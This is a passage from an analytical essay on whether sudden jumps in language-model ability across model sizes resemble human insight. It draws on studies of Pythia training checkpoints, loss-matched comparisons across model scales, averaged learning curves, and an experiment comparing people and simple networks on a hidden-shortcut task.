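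Borsboom's solution does not work here, because the 13-billion-parameter model would have the same size and the same score if every other model disappeared. Size is like smoking in that it does not depend on comparison with others, as rank does. The counterfactual therefore has to be about an individual, as Weinberger required, and the most natural individual is the design. If OpenAI had trained this design with more parameters, the resulting network would have been able to add.

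Similarly, someone might say that a bungalow would have had a view of the sea if the builders had added a second floor. That may be true, and it may be a good reason to build the next house higher, but the bungalow never gained a view. The statement compares the existing house with one the builders could have made from the same plans. The claim about the 13-billion model also compares an actual training run with a possible one. It does not describe an event, because it does not identify a time when any network went from failing to succeeding.

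There is also no single network that a given model would have been at a larger size. The same seed gives unrelated starting parameters at different sizes, so "this model, but larger" could refer to any of many possible training runs. Where success depends partly on luck, we may be able to say only that a failed run would have been more likely to succeed at a larger size, not that it would have succeeded.

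A speaker might instead mean that engineers could enlarge the finished network. That claim is about one learner, but it requires different evidence, because enlarging a network with a method such as Net2Net adds no ability until engineers train it further. By contrast, platform shoes would immediately let Einstein reach as high as a taller person.

### When differences between people match changes within them

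Researchers can learn about changes in one person from differences between people when a condition called ergodicity holds. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* (von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle, 2020) defines it for measurements taken from many people at many times. In the strict version, every person's measurements follow the same distribution at every time, with the same variances and correlations. A weaker version requires only that the pattern across people at one time match the pattern across times in one person.

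Taller people tend to be heavier, and a child who grows taller also tends to get heavier. So if we know only that a child has grown taller, we can reasonably guess that the child has gained weight, even if all our data come from comparing different people.

Good typists tend to be both faster and more accurate than others, but when one typist tries to go faster than usual, she makes more mistakes. In a worked example by von Oertzen and colleagues, the correlation between speed and accuracy is +0.5 between typists and −0.5 within each typist. A manager who saw only the comparison between typists might tell everyone to type faster to reduce errors, and errors would increase. Giving the two correlations equal weight wouldn't help, because they average to zero.

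In actual data, too, the patterns found across people often differ from those found within one person. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this tendency as a general factor, *g*. According to von Oertzen and colleagues, *g* seems to explain far less of the variation in a single person's scores over time. *Person, Population, Mechanism* (Lundh, 2023) describes similar findings about personality and fear. Personality questionnaires usually show five factors when researchers compare people, but when Molenaar and Campbell followed individuals over time, they found two, three or four, depending on the person. In data that Fisher and colleagues analysed, people who were more afraid also avoided more, but a few individuals avoided less when they were more afraid.

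The lack of ergodicity is usually a matter of degree and depends on which measurements one compares. A scaling curve compares model size with test score. Size normally stays constant throughout a training run, so there is no relation between size and score within a single model to match the relation between models. Borsboom and colleagues call a psychological trait "locally irrelevant" if it explains differences between people but is so stable that it explains no variation within them. The number of parameters fits that description during an ordinary training run.

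Pretraining loss is more like height, since it differs between models and also falls during each training run. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, models of three sizes began to beat chance on a set of exams at about the same loss. By comparing models with equal loss, the researchers therefore learned something about how a single model's score would change as its loss fell. Other researchers have tested more directly whether model size can serve as a proxy for training time.

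A comparison between individuals would not be a record of change even if ergodicity held perfectly. A chart of the heights and weights of 100 adults might predict exactly how much weight a child will gain with each centimetre of height, but it does not record anyone's growth.

### Smooth averages of sudden learners

Averages can mislead in the opposite direction, by making sudden changes in individuals look gradual. If ten people each acquire a skill overnight, one person per night over ten nights, the group's average success rate rises in a straight line from 0% to 100%, by 10 percentage points a day.

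William Estes warned psychologists in 1956 that an infinite variety of individual curves could lie behind one average curve, as Smith and Ell (2015) report in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*. They also simulated 50 learners, who each did 100 blocks of six trials. Each learner's true accuracy jumped from about 50% to nearly 100% between two blocks, but at a different point for each learner. The average curve therefore rose gradually, even though no individual learner improved that way.

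A better method, the backward learning curve, lines learners up by when they learned. Researchers find the block at which each person begins a long run of good performance, call it block 0, and average the learners' performance at each block before and after it. When Smith and Ell did this for their imaginary learners, the leap reappeared.

They then looked at people who had learned to sort striped patterns into two categories by a rule. Before block 0 the participants averaged 56% correct, hardly better than chance, and afterwards 97%. Most of this gain, about 40 percentage points, came between one block of six trials and the next. A second experiment, with rectangles that differed in size and in the density of their dots, gave almost the same result.

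Lining people up in this way can exaggerate a leap, because block 0 is by definition the start of a good run and the block before it cannot be a good one. To measure this effect, Smith and Ell simulated 676 kinds of learner whose true accuracy rose by 0 to 50 points. The simulated learners who appeared to leap as far as the real participants had true gains of about 40 points or more, so the method created very little of the leap.

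Smith and Ell also report that leading models of how people learn categories could not reproduce these leaps, and they think this is because the models learn by many small adjustments. That may be right for those models, but small adjustments can produce sudden improvement, as the sudden drops in loss in Chen and colleagues' 18-parameter network showed. The results for people cover only tasks that a person can solve by finding a simple rule.

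Research on animals has a similar history. In *Slow or sudden* (2022), Moore and Kuchibhotla trace the warning about group averages from the 1930s, through Estes, to explicit analyses nearly 50 years after his. The best known of these is a 2004 paper by Gallistel and colleagues. Moore and Kuchibhotla argue that averaging has helped give the impression that animals learn slowly from rewards, when individual animals often improve in steps. Researchers also average each animal's trials over a whole training session, which can make a sudden improvement in the middle of a session look like a slight rise from one day to the next.

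Performance may also lag behind knowledge. Kuchibhotla and colleagues trained mice to lick a spout for water after one tone and to hold back after another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better in occasional trials without water than in ordinary trials. Moore and Kuchibhotla conclude that the mice learned the rule quickly but came to act on it more slowly, perhaps because thirsty mice lick too eagerly when water is available. If so, even a single animal's learning curve can look gradual when the animal learned the rule quickly.

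So the steepness of a group curve does not show whether any individual changed suddenly. But unlike a rise on a scaling curve, a rise in an averaged learning curve means that at least one learner improved, because every point averages the same learners at a different time.

Tests of checkpoints from one training run can show how a model learned an ability only if the checkpoints are close together. If researchers saved only ten checkpoints from a run of 100,000 steps, an ability that appeared within 50 steps and one that grew over 10,000 steps could give the same ten scores.

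## Sudden changes within a training run

Every model on the high side of a cross-scale jump began with random parameters, so it must have gained its ability during training. This gives a defender of the comparison with insight a good reply. Although no model moves along the scaling curve, perhaps each of the larger models changed suddenly during training, the smaller ones did not, and those changes produced the jump.

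Whether the reply works depends on how models gain abilities during training and how much of that history is still visible in their final scores.

### Fifty training runs

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (New York University, June 2026) uses the public checkpoints of the Pythia family to follow 50 training runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and left 154 checkpoints, which are close together at the start (steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512) and 1,000 steps apart from step 1,000 on.

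The researchers gave each model an unfinished text and checked which next token it rated most probable. In the copying task, the text is a string followed by the same string without its last token, such as "1 … 9 1 … 8", and the right answer is "9". In three other tasks, the model has to complete the word "attention", which appeared earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or work out whether the next name in a sentence is John or Mary.

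A model counts as having the ability if the right token is its top choice at the last checkpoint. The point of emergence, T, is then the first step at which the right token comes top:

T = min { t : argmax_y p_t(y | x) = y* }

Here x is the text, y* is the correct token, and p_t(y | x) is the probability that the network at step t assigns to token y. The token with the highest probability is argmax_y p_t(y | x).

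Testing every checkpoint of every run would have been slow, so the researchers tested one in the middle, then searched the earlier half if it succeeded and the later half if it failed, and so on. This works only if a network keeps giving the right answer once it starts to, and they report that this held. They put T halfway between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it, so for most of the run their estimate can be off by up to 500 steps.

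Some of the smaller models never learned to copy, but at 160 million and 410 million parameters, the models trained from all ten seeds did. Models of the same size learned at different steps, even though they differed only in their seed, and larger models learned earlier on average. The other tasks showed the same trends. Small models had trouble naming the right person, and at around 124 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 small, the models from most seeds still could not do it.

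The gains were also abrupt. The probability of the right token stayed very low until the point of emergence, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this, because a probability can rise by any amount. But the checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run, so a gain that took 900 steps would look the same as one that took five.

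Unlike the jump across scales, each of these gains is an event in a single network, which could not copy the string at one step and could at a later step. So the defender is right that sudden changes happen in training, at least in models of this size and on tasks this simple. The researchers say they do not know whether the result extends to larger models or more sophisticated abilities.

### Moving attention patterns between checkpoints

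The researchers then looked for what had changed inside the networks. For each position in a text, an attention head computes weights that determine how much information it takes from each available position. Before a model could copy, the relevant heads spread their weights almost evenly. Once it could, one head concentrated its weight on the previous token, and another on the part of the first string that the model had to copy.

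To test whether these patterns mattered, the researchers gave the same text to the checkpoints just before and just after the gain. They recorded one head's attention weights in the later checkpoint and made the same head in the earlier checkpoint use them, without altering any parameters. The head normally outputs SV, where V is the information at each position and S is the head's own attention weights. Now it output S′V, with S′ taken from the later checkpoint. They did this for every head in turn, ranked the heads by how much the probability of the right token rose, and then replaced the attention weights of the top 16 together.

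The earlier checkpoint now did almost as well as the later one. Replacing fewer heads helped less, which suggests that the ability depends on several heads with complementary patterns. The earlier network must already have contained most of what copying requires apart from the attention patterns. However, the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same text they used to measure the result, which biases the test toward a large effect. They also left out heads whose attention was shifting toward the first token at every position, a common pattern that they considered uninformative.

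This test makes sense only within one run. A given head in a given layer is the same head at both checkpoints, so its weights can be moved from one checkpoint to the same position in the other. The heads of a 14-million-parameter model have no such counterparts in a 410-million-parameter model.

Natural language has no single correct attention pattern, so the researchers also built tasks that have one. In one task, a row of 16 random bits is followed by a second row of 16, and each bit in the second row encodes whether the sum of three particular bits in the first is odd or even. A one-layer network had to learn which three. Its loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped each time it learned the rule for one more output bit. During one such drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct positions. When the researchers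 added a bias toward the correct positions from the start, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

Results from these small networks may also explain why larger models learn such things sooner. Adding attention heads improved learning, and the researchers suspect this is because each head can find a useful pattern independently, so having more heads raises the chance that one will. But more parameters did not always help. Networks with eight or twelve layers failed to learn the same task in 10,000 steps, although a single layer was enough.

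### Can anyone predict the step?

In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) claims that the timing of an ability's appearance is predictable, even though it looks like luck if the seed decides it, and calls the evidence a "direct counterexample" to the Pythia researchers' conclusion. Dong, an independent researcher working alone, released the preprint in July 2026, a month after theirs.

Dong's main case is induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains A followed by B and later A again, an induction head finds the earlier A and raises the probability of B. It relies on a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one and forms earlier in training. Dong measured when each head's attention score passed 0.5 in five Pythia models and found that the induction head took about 1.241 times as many training steps as the previous-token head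 to reach that score. If the previous-token head reached it at step 1,000, the induction head should reach it at about step 1,241.

Dong fixed this ratio before testing it on six other Pythia models. All six predictions fell within 25% of the measured step, with a median error of 5%. In OLMo-1B, a model from a different family, the ratio was 1.244. As a check, Dong also predicted induction from 200 randomly chosen heads, and the error rose to about 42%.

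That is an impressive result for such a simple rule, but the test is narrower than it sounds. Five of the six new models were versions of Pythia trained on text without duplicates, so they closely resembled the models Dong had used to find the ratio. Public checkpoints are also too far apart to show a gap of 241 steps, so Dong had to estimate the arrival times by interpolation. Other reasonable choices of threshold and interpolation gave median errors between 4.4% and 13%.

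More importantly, the prediction relies on an earlier event in the same run. If a seed delays the previous-token head, by Dong's rule it also delays induction, and nobody could have predicted before training began when either would appear. The test compared different models rather than repeated seeds of one size, so it does not address the variation that the Pythia researchers found, and both claims can be true.

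Some of Dong's other experiments better support the case for sudden change. Dong continued training small Pythia models on ordinary text mixed with passages of repeated tokens. Induction appeared in all ten runs where the share of these passages was high enough, and in none of the twelve where it was too low. The models that gained induction did so at a step Dong had more or less chosen, and their size never changed.

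### What the final score records

Let T(N, s) be the step at which a run of size N with seed s acquires an ability, and let T be infinite if it never would. Training stops at step τ. If the ability is something a model either has or lacks, the final score is

score(N, s) = 1 if T(N, s) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

A point on the scaling curve shows only whether T came before the end of training, not how long before or how quickly the ability arrived.

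Suppose four models acquire an ability at the steps in the second column. The other columns give their final scores for three choices of τ.

| Size (parameters) | T | Training stops at 30,000 | Training stops at 50,000 | Training stops at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 160,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 million | 80,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 400 million | 40,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 800 million | 20,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

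If training stops at step 30,000, the jump lies between 400 million and 800 million parameters. At 50,000 steps it lies between 200 million and 400 million, and at 100,000 steps between 100 million and 200 million. The researcher's choice of stopping point moves the jump, but it doesn't affect when or how fast any earlier change happened.

The table does not depend on sudden learning either. If each model improved steadily over the last quarter of the time before T, the 400-million model would climb from 0% to 100% between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and the 200-million model between steps 60,000 and 80,000. Every score in the table would stay the same, because no model would be partway through its climb at any of the three stopping points.

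Dong measured Pythia models on a task that requires picking up labels from examples in the input. The 70-million-parameter model never succeeded in 143,000 training steps, while the 160-million model succeeded from about step 12,400 and the 410-million model from about step 3,900. The jump therefore falls between 70 million and 160 million parameters in the finished models, but at step 10,000 it would have fallen between 160 million and 410 million.

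A run planned for 10,000 steps would differ from a longer run stopped after 10,000 steps, because developers usually shrink the parameter adjustments on a schedule that ends when training ends. T may therefore depend somewhat on τ. This complicates the arithmetic, but the final score still provides no extra information about speed.

When T varies with the seed, the curve depends on the probability that T ≤ τ. The Pythia researchers' guess about attention heads shows how size could enter. Suppose that each head has a 1% chance of finding the right pattern in any 1,000 steps, and one success is enough. The probability that a network with H heads has succeeded after k thousand steps is

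P(T ≤ 1,000k) = 1 − 0.99^(Hk)

After 10,000 steps, 55% of networks with 8 heads and 96% of those with 32 would have succeeded. The share would rise gradually with size, even though each successful network would have changed suddenly.

A scaling curve with enough points can give some indirect evidence about how fast models learn a skill. If learning is slow and researchers train many models at closely spaced sizes, some of them should end training with the skill only partly learned. When hardly any do, the climb is probably short compared with the differences in T. GPT-3's curve has too few models for this. Its 13-billion-parameter model, which got 8% of the three-digit sums right, may have been partway through a slow climb, at the beginning of a fast one, or at the limit of what it could learn.

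A high score does show that an event occurred in a model's training, since the model must have acquired the ability at some point. But one high-scoring model is enough to show that. The boundary between high-scoring and low-scoring models shows only which of them had acquired the ability by the time they were tested, and testing them after more training might put the boundary at a different scale.

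### Different sizes at equal loss

Another version of the objection is that a small model at the end of its training may behave just like a large model partway through. The scaling curve would then resemble the history of one large model, even though it consists of several models. This would be a case of ergodicity, where differences between individuals match changes within one individual over time.

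There is good evidence for something close to this. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied checkpoints of six of Meta's OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They measured each checkpoint's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

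They then tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. When they plotted average accuracy against perplexity, the curves for the different sizes largely overlapped. A small model late in training did about as well as a large one early in training at the same perplexity. The curves separated when they plotted accuracy against steps, tokens or computation instead. Larger models did better after the same number of steps or tokens, but smaller models, except the very smallest, did better for the same amount of computation.

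Xia and colleagues also tracked how well models predicted individual tokens. After a tenth of its training, a 1.3-billion-parameter model had stopped improving on some tokens, and the larger models had stopped improving on the same tokens by that point in their own training. The smaller models were still improving on many tokens that the 175-billion-parameter model had stopped improving on. The researchers conclude that models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order, and that large models get further.

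Du and colleagues found the same pattern in models they trained themselves. Besides their three large runs, they trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. On twelve tests in English and Chinese, models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size or amount of training. When they plotted the scores against computation instead, most of the results for different sizes did not fall on the same curve.

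Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, put the match to practical use. They worked with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and described the scores by

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises after that. On four tests, the 3-billion-parameter model scored at or very near the guessing level throughout training, while the two larger models rose above it.

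The researchers wanted to predict E from the 3-billion model alone. They fine-tuned its checkpoints, training them further on examples of the task, and the rise then began at a higher loss. The more examples they used, the further E moved. They extrapolated back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt to predict the loss at which the ordinary models would start to improve. Their predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. On two of the tests, they could do this with models trained using only about a quarter of the computation of the first model to succeed.

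Researchers can therefore use checkpoints of one small model to learn a good deal about larger models they have not yet trained. But matching scores at equal loss do not make the small model an earlier stage of a large one, or show how fast either model improved.

### A bend in loss is not a jump in time

The missing information about speed matters most for thresholds such as the loss of about 2.2 at which Du and colleagues' models began to beat chance on MMLU. Their plot has a visible corner there, but this does not show that a model suddenly gets better at that point in training, because the horizontal axis shows loss, which falls quickly early in training and ever more slowly later.

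By the chain rule, the speed at which a score P changes over time t is

dP/dt = (dP/dL) × (dL/dt)

Even if accuracy rises steeply as loss falls, it rises slowly over time when loss is barely falling. As an invented example, suppose that loss after D billion tokens is L = 1.7 + 3/D^(1/3), and that below a loss of 2.2 accuracy gains ten points each time loss falls by 0.1.

| Tokens (billions) | Loss | Accuracy |
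|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.3 | 25% |
| 216 | 2.2 | 25% |
| 422 | 2.1 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 45% |
| 3,375 | 1.9 | 55% |

Plotted against loss, accuracy rises in a straight line after the corner. The first ten points take about 200 billion tokens, the next ten almost 600 billion, and the ten after that more than 2,000 billion. Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. At that spacing, the invented model would gain around three points between checkpoints just after the corner, and less later. Accuracy does start to rise at a loss of 2.2, but the model improves gradually rather than going straight from failure to success.

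Plotting performance against loss can also make a fast improvement look gradual. This can happen very early in training, when loss falls a long way in a few hundred steps. If a model learned to copy strings within 100 steps late in training, however, its average loss would barely change in that time, so the gain would look almost vertical whether plotted against steps or loss.

### Where the match breaks down

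Models of different sizes behave alike at equal loss only under certain conditions. Du and colleagues used the same training text, design and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) for all their models. Otherwise, the loss values would not be comparable. For example, a tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions, which raises its average loss per token even if the model is no worse.

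Even when every model's loss is measured on the same text, models with equal loss can still differ in ability. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text, measuring loss on a separate collection of web pages. On two tests, the second version began to improve at a higher loss than the first, so training text affects what a model can do at a given loss. The training method can matter too, since the grown LIDAS network solved more mathematical word problems than an ordinary network of the same size and loss.

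Exceptions occur even among models with the same design and data. When Du and colleagues took figures from Meta's published plots for LLaMA, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that Meta had smoothed the curves, but could not check without the checkpoints. Xia and colleagues created an exception by generating text to which a 125-million-parameter model assigned a higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did. One example continues "Fortunately, the day wasn't all" with "that great", which is grammatical but an odd thing to call fortunate. The smallest model kept getting better at predicting such text, while larger ones eventually got worse at it. So two models can have the same perplexity while one is getting better at predicting some texts and the other is getting worse.

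Pythia runs that differ only in their seed learned to copy at different steps, though they should have nearly the same loss at each step. If they do, loss cannot determine exactly when a particular run acquires a particular ability. Loss predicts averages over many questions much better than single answers.

The same distinction helps with a conflict in the evidence. Xia and colleagues report that accuracy grew smoothly during training, though with large fluctuations, on 6 BIG-Bench tasks where the scores of finished models jump with size. They knew of earlier work that had found a sudden change when induction heads form, but saw nothing like it in what they examined. The Pythia researchers, by contrast, saw sudden gains in every case they examined.

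One reason may be that the Pythia researchers tested a single text at a time. When they tried several texts for the copying task, the same model began to copy them correctly at different training steps. In seven training runs of a 410-million-parameter model, the sets of 16 most important heads for two texts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance. The researchers speculate that a model may learn how to copy all at once but learn separately for different texts when to copy.

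A test score averages over many questions, just as a group's learning curve averages over people. If a model starts to answer one more question correctly every 500 steps, its score on a 100-question test rises evenly over 50,000 steps, even though its answer to each question changes suddenly. Xia and colleagues' smooth curves are therefore compatible with abrupt changes on single questions, but they do not show that any took place.

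### Four combinations

Suddenness within runs and suddenness across sizes can occur together or separately, and each combination has at least a plausible case:

| | Abrupt across sizes | Gradual across sizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt within a run** | Copying a string in Pythia: some small models never learn it, and all ten seeds do at 160 million parameters | Pretraining loss, if it is the sum of many small skills that a model learns abruptly at different times |
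| **Gradual within a run** | The six BIG-Bench tasks on which finished OPT models jump but accuracy grows smoothly in training | Answering trivia questions (TriviaQA) and choosing likely continuations (HellaSwag) in the models trained by Du and colleagues |

According to the quantization model, a hypothesis from 2023, language models learn many separate skills in sudden steps, and pretraining loss looks smooth because it averages over all of them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* supports the hypothesis by finding such steps in four tasks, but four tasks are far from enough to show that a model's entire loss is made up of them.

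Du and colleagues dispute part of the evidence for the BIG-Bench case. Xia and colleagues had also measured the perplexity of the correct options, which improved smoothly. But a model can assign higher probability to correct and incorrect options at the same time, which does not help it choose between them. In the OPT models, the probabilities of the two began to diverge only late in training, and on the six tasks accuracy rose strongly once perplexity fell below 8, a point one could reasonably call a threshold.

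A case's place in the table also depends on how researchers average. If they train one model of each size and the failures happen to be all at the smaller sizes, copying counts as abrupt across sizes. If they plotted the share of ten seeds that succeed at each size, the rise could be more gradual, and copying would move to the cell on its right even though all 50 runs stayed the same.

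## Whether a jump across scale can be an analogue of insight

One thing can be a useful analogue of another without being an instance of it. Teachers explain electric circuits with pumps and pipes, for example, because voltage and pressure behave in similar ways. So a jump across scale might resemble an insight closely enough for the comparison to be useful, even though the numbered argument shows that it is not one.

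### What an analogy has to do

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument from analogy starts with known similarities between two things and concludes that a further feature of one, or something like it, also belongs to the other. Someone who calls a jump on a scaling curve "like insight" usually invites the conclusion that there was a moment when a model suddenly understood something.

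The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished formal from material analogies. A formal analogy holds between two systems that fit the same abstract theory. For example, the voltage drop along a wire is proportional to the current, just as the pressure drop along a pipe is proportional to the flow. A material analogy consists of similarities that people can observe without such a theory, like those between an echo and a reflection in a mirror.

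An example from Peter Achinstein shows that formal similarity can be worthless on its own. When applied to swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does when applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

Hesse required the two things in a scientific analogy to have observable similarities, and the features they share to be causally linked to the feature we infer. She also ruled out analogies between things we know differ in an essential respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers her first two conditions too strict. Mathematicians rely on purely formal analogies, and Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning from a list of resemblances between lightning and electricity, without knowing of a causal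 connection. But even under a looser standard, the similarities must be relevant to the conclusion.

### Ninety-nine people and ninety-nine networks

The most detailed comparison of insight with learning in neural networks does not involve scale. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) gave 99 people and 99 tiny networks a task with a hidden shortcut.

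The human participants watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed one of two keys. At first, the correct key depended only on the direction of movement, a rule they had to discover from feedback, and the dots were randomly orange or purple. On the hardest trials, only 5% of the dots moved together, and people did little better than chance. After 400 trials, the colour began to match the correct key, but nobody told the participants. Anyone who noticed could ignore the movement and get nearly every trial right.

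After another 400 trials, 57 people reported using the colour, and 42 said they had not noticed or used it. On the hardest trials near the end, the people who reported using it got 91% right, and the others got 69%.

Networks cannot fill in a questionnaire, so the researchers also needed a way to identify sudden improvement from behaviour alone. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials:

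y(t) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + e^(−m(t − t_s)))

Here t is time in the experiment, t_s is the midpoint of the climb and m sets its steepness. At the midpoint, accuracy rises at a rate of m(y_max − y_min)/4. After a correction for how well the curve fitted, Löwe and colleagues counted a switch as sudden if this rate was higher than that of every person in a control group of 20, for whom the colour never became useful. By this standard, 49 of the 99 people switched suddenly, and 39 of those 49 had also reported using the colour. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

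| | Reported using the colour | Did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched suddenly** | 39 | 10 |
| **Did not switch suddenly** | 18 | 32 |

The 18 people who reported the rule without a sudden switch may have come to use it gradually, or their data may have been too noisy to show a switch. Some of the ten who switched without reporting the rule may be false positives. With only 20 controls, a person who never used the colour would have about a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding them all, so on average about two of the 42 non-reporters would do so.

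The sudden switchers switched on average 130 trials after the colour became useful, but some did so almost at once and others after about 300 trials. The switch itself often took only a few trials, or 15 to 30 seconds.

Each network had two inputs, one for motion and one for colour, and chose a key according to whether this sum was positive or negative:

g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + noise

The network multiplies each of its two inputs, x_m and x_c, by a weight w and a gate g, and training adjusts the weights and gates a little after every trial. The researchers added random noise to these adjustments, along with a penalty that pulls the gates toward zero. They set the strength of each network's motion signal so that, before the colour became useful, the network did about as well as one particular person.

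Löwe and colleagues used the same procedure with 99 control networks and found that 46 switched suddenly, after an average of 175 trials. The networks that switched were no more likely than chance would predict to be paired with people who switched, so the matched skill at judging motion does not explain which networks found the shortcut.

The resemblance to people depended on the researchers' choice of penalty. Networks with a milder penalty, or none, learned to use the colour sooner and did better on the task, but they did not show the same variation in whether and when they switched. When the researchers added a hidden layer of 48 units, only 18% of the networks switched abruptly after a delay.

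Löwe and colleagues limit their claim to behaviour. They write that present-day machines clearly cannot have aha moments because they lack awareness of their own thinking. They also acknowledge that the task differs from most insight problems, because the participants already had a method that worked and were not searching for a new solution.

### Five marks of insight

Löwe and colleagues compared people and networks on three features of insight: it comes suddenly, after a variable delay, and only to some individuals. Psychologists usually add restructuring and the "aha" feeling, which *The Memory Superiority Effect of Induced Insight in Semantic Versus Perceptual Levels* describes as insight's cognitive and affective components.

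| Mark | Where one has to look | Transition within a training run | Jump across scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenness | One individual over time | Yes, if checkpoints are close together | No |
| Delay | One individual over time | Yes | No |
| Selective occurrence | Several individuals | Only by comparing runs | Yes, but only for success at the task |
| Restructuring | One individual over time | Arguably | No |
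| "Aha" feeling | One individual's experience | No evidence of it | No |

In the dot experiment, the delay is the time between the colour becoming useful and a particular person beginning to use it. GPT-3's addition curve doesn't measure time. The long flat stretch before its climb consists of six small models, none of which develops into the 13-billion-parameter model, so it isn't a delay, even though it can look like an impasse.

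Selective occurrence is the only one of the five marks that a comparison of individuals can show, and it can do so only in part. If Löwe and colleagues had tested people only at the end, they would have found that some did very well on the hardest trials and others did not, but they could not have told which of the successful people had switched suddenly.

The 99 networks were all the same size and differed by chance, so they are more like the counting networks Zhao and colleagues trained with different seeds than like the models on a scaling curve.

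Restructuring is harder to classify. Löwe and colleagues call their model "devoid of complex mechanisms such as restructuring", but they also say they want to show how fast restructuring can occur in simple networks. In the networks that switched, the average colour gate rose from about zero to 0.7 and the average motion gate fell from 0.5 to 0.2. These networks came to rely on a different part of their input, which is at least a simple counterpart to seeing a problem in a new way. The attention heads in Pythia that moved from spreading their weights evenly to focusing on the relevant token changed in a comparable way. Two models of different sizes may also rely on different parts of their input, but neither has moved from one way of handling the problem to the other.

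### The same kind of event

No single learner undergoes a jump across scale. The most ambitious analogy, which likens the jump to a puzzle solver's moment of insight, therefore fails for the scaling curve. A defender has to apply it to a single training run instead, where networks do acquire abilities, sometimes abruptly.

The analogy has real support there. The dot experiment shows that one learner can change suddenly after a long delay while a single rule makes small adjustments throughout. So a sudden improvement, in a person or a network, is not by itself evidence of a special mechanism for insight. This weakens one reason to think that insight must differ from ordinary learning, but it does not show that people's insights come about in the same way as the networks' sudden changes.

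Most training runs still differ from solving a word puzzle in an important way. The person who thinks of "bitter" already knew the word and only had to find it, while a network in training changes its parameters and gains an ability it can use on many later problems. A reasoning model that finds a solution partway through a long answer is closer to the puzzle solver, since its parameters stay the same. In both cases, the analogue of insight happens within one model and does not involve the difference between a small model and a large one.

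### The same curve

A more modest analogy claims only that both curves have the same shape. If we replace time with the logarithm of model size N in the formula for the dot experiment, we get a reasonable description of many scaling curves:

y(N) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + e^(−m(log N − log N_s)))

This is a formal analogy in Hesse's sense, and such analogies can be powerful. Engineers can predict the stresses in a twisted structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. But those equations describe how each system works, while the S-shaped curve is only a convenient summary of scores. Löwe and colleagues chose it because it fitted their data better than a straight line or a single step.

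The midpoint and slope also mean different things in the two formulas. For a person, the midpoint t_s is a time and the slope is in points per trial, while for a family of models, the midpoint N_s is a size and the slope is in points per unit of log size. We can infer from the human curve that the person changed around t_s, but from the model curve we can infer only that models smaller than N_s tend to fail and larger ones tend to succeed. Item response curves have the same shape, and a steep one is not usually taken as evidence of insight.

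The shared mathematics does let researchers borrow methods. In the dot experiment, a control group showed how steep a curve could look with no rule to discover. For scaling curves, repeated runs with new seeds could serve the same purpose. They would help researchers decide whether a jump is real, but not whether it resembles insight in any other way.

### A shared threshold

Perhaps the curves look alike because they have similar causes. On this view, some quantity grows gradually in both cases, and behaviour changes sharply when that quantity passes a threshold. This similarity would bring the analogy closer to meeting Hesse's causal condition.

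The dot networks have a calculable threshold. Before the colour becomes useful, it agrees with the correct key only about half the time, so feedback doesn't consistently push the colour gate open, and the penalty holds the gate near zero. The colour weight has no penalty, and random noise in training can make it grow. This growth has no visible effect on the network's choices while the gate is almost closed. Löwe and colleagues call it "silent knowledge". When the colour became useful, the average colour weight was 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others.

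For a positive weight and a gate just above zero, and leaving out the noise, the published learning rule opens the gate further on a given trial only if

x_c × w_c × e > λ

Here x_c is the strength of the colour signal, about 0.22, λ is the penalty, 0.07, and the shortfall e is how far the network's output is from the correct value. With a colour weight of 1.2, the gate opens further whenever the shortfall is more than about 0.27. With a weight of 0.4, the shortfall has to be more than about 0.80, so many more trials push the gate back toward zero. Once the gate starts to open, the weight grows faster, which opens the gate faster, and the network soon relies on the colour.

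An experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave a new set of 99 networks the average weights of the networks that had switched, leaving the gates unchanged. The number that switched rose from 46 to 70. Silent knowledge therefore makes a switch more likely but does not guarantee it.

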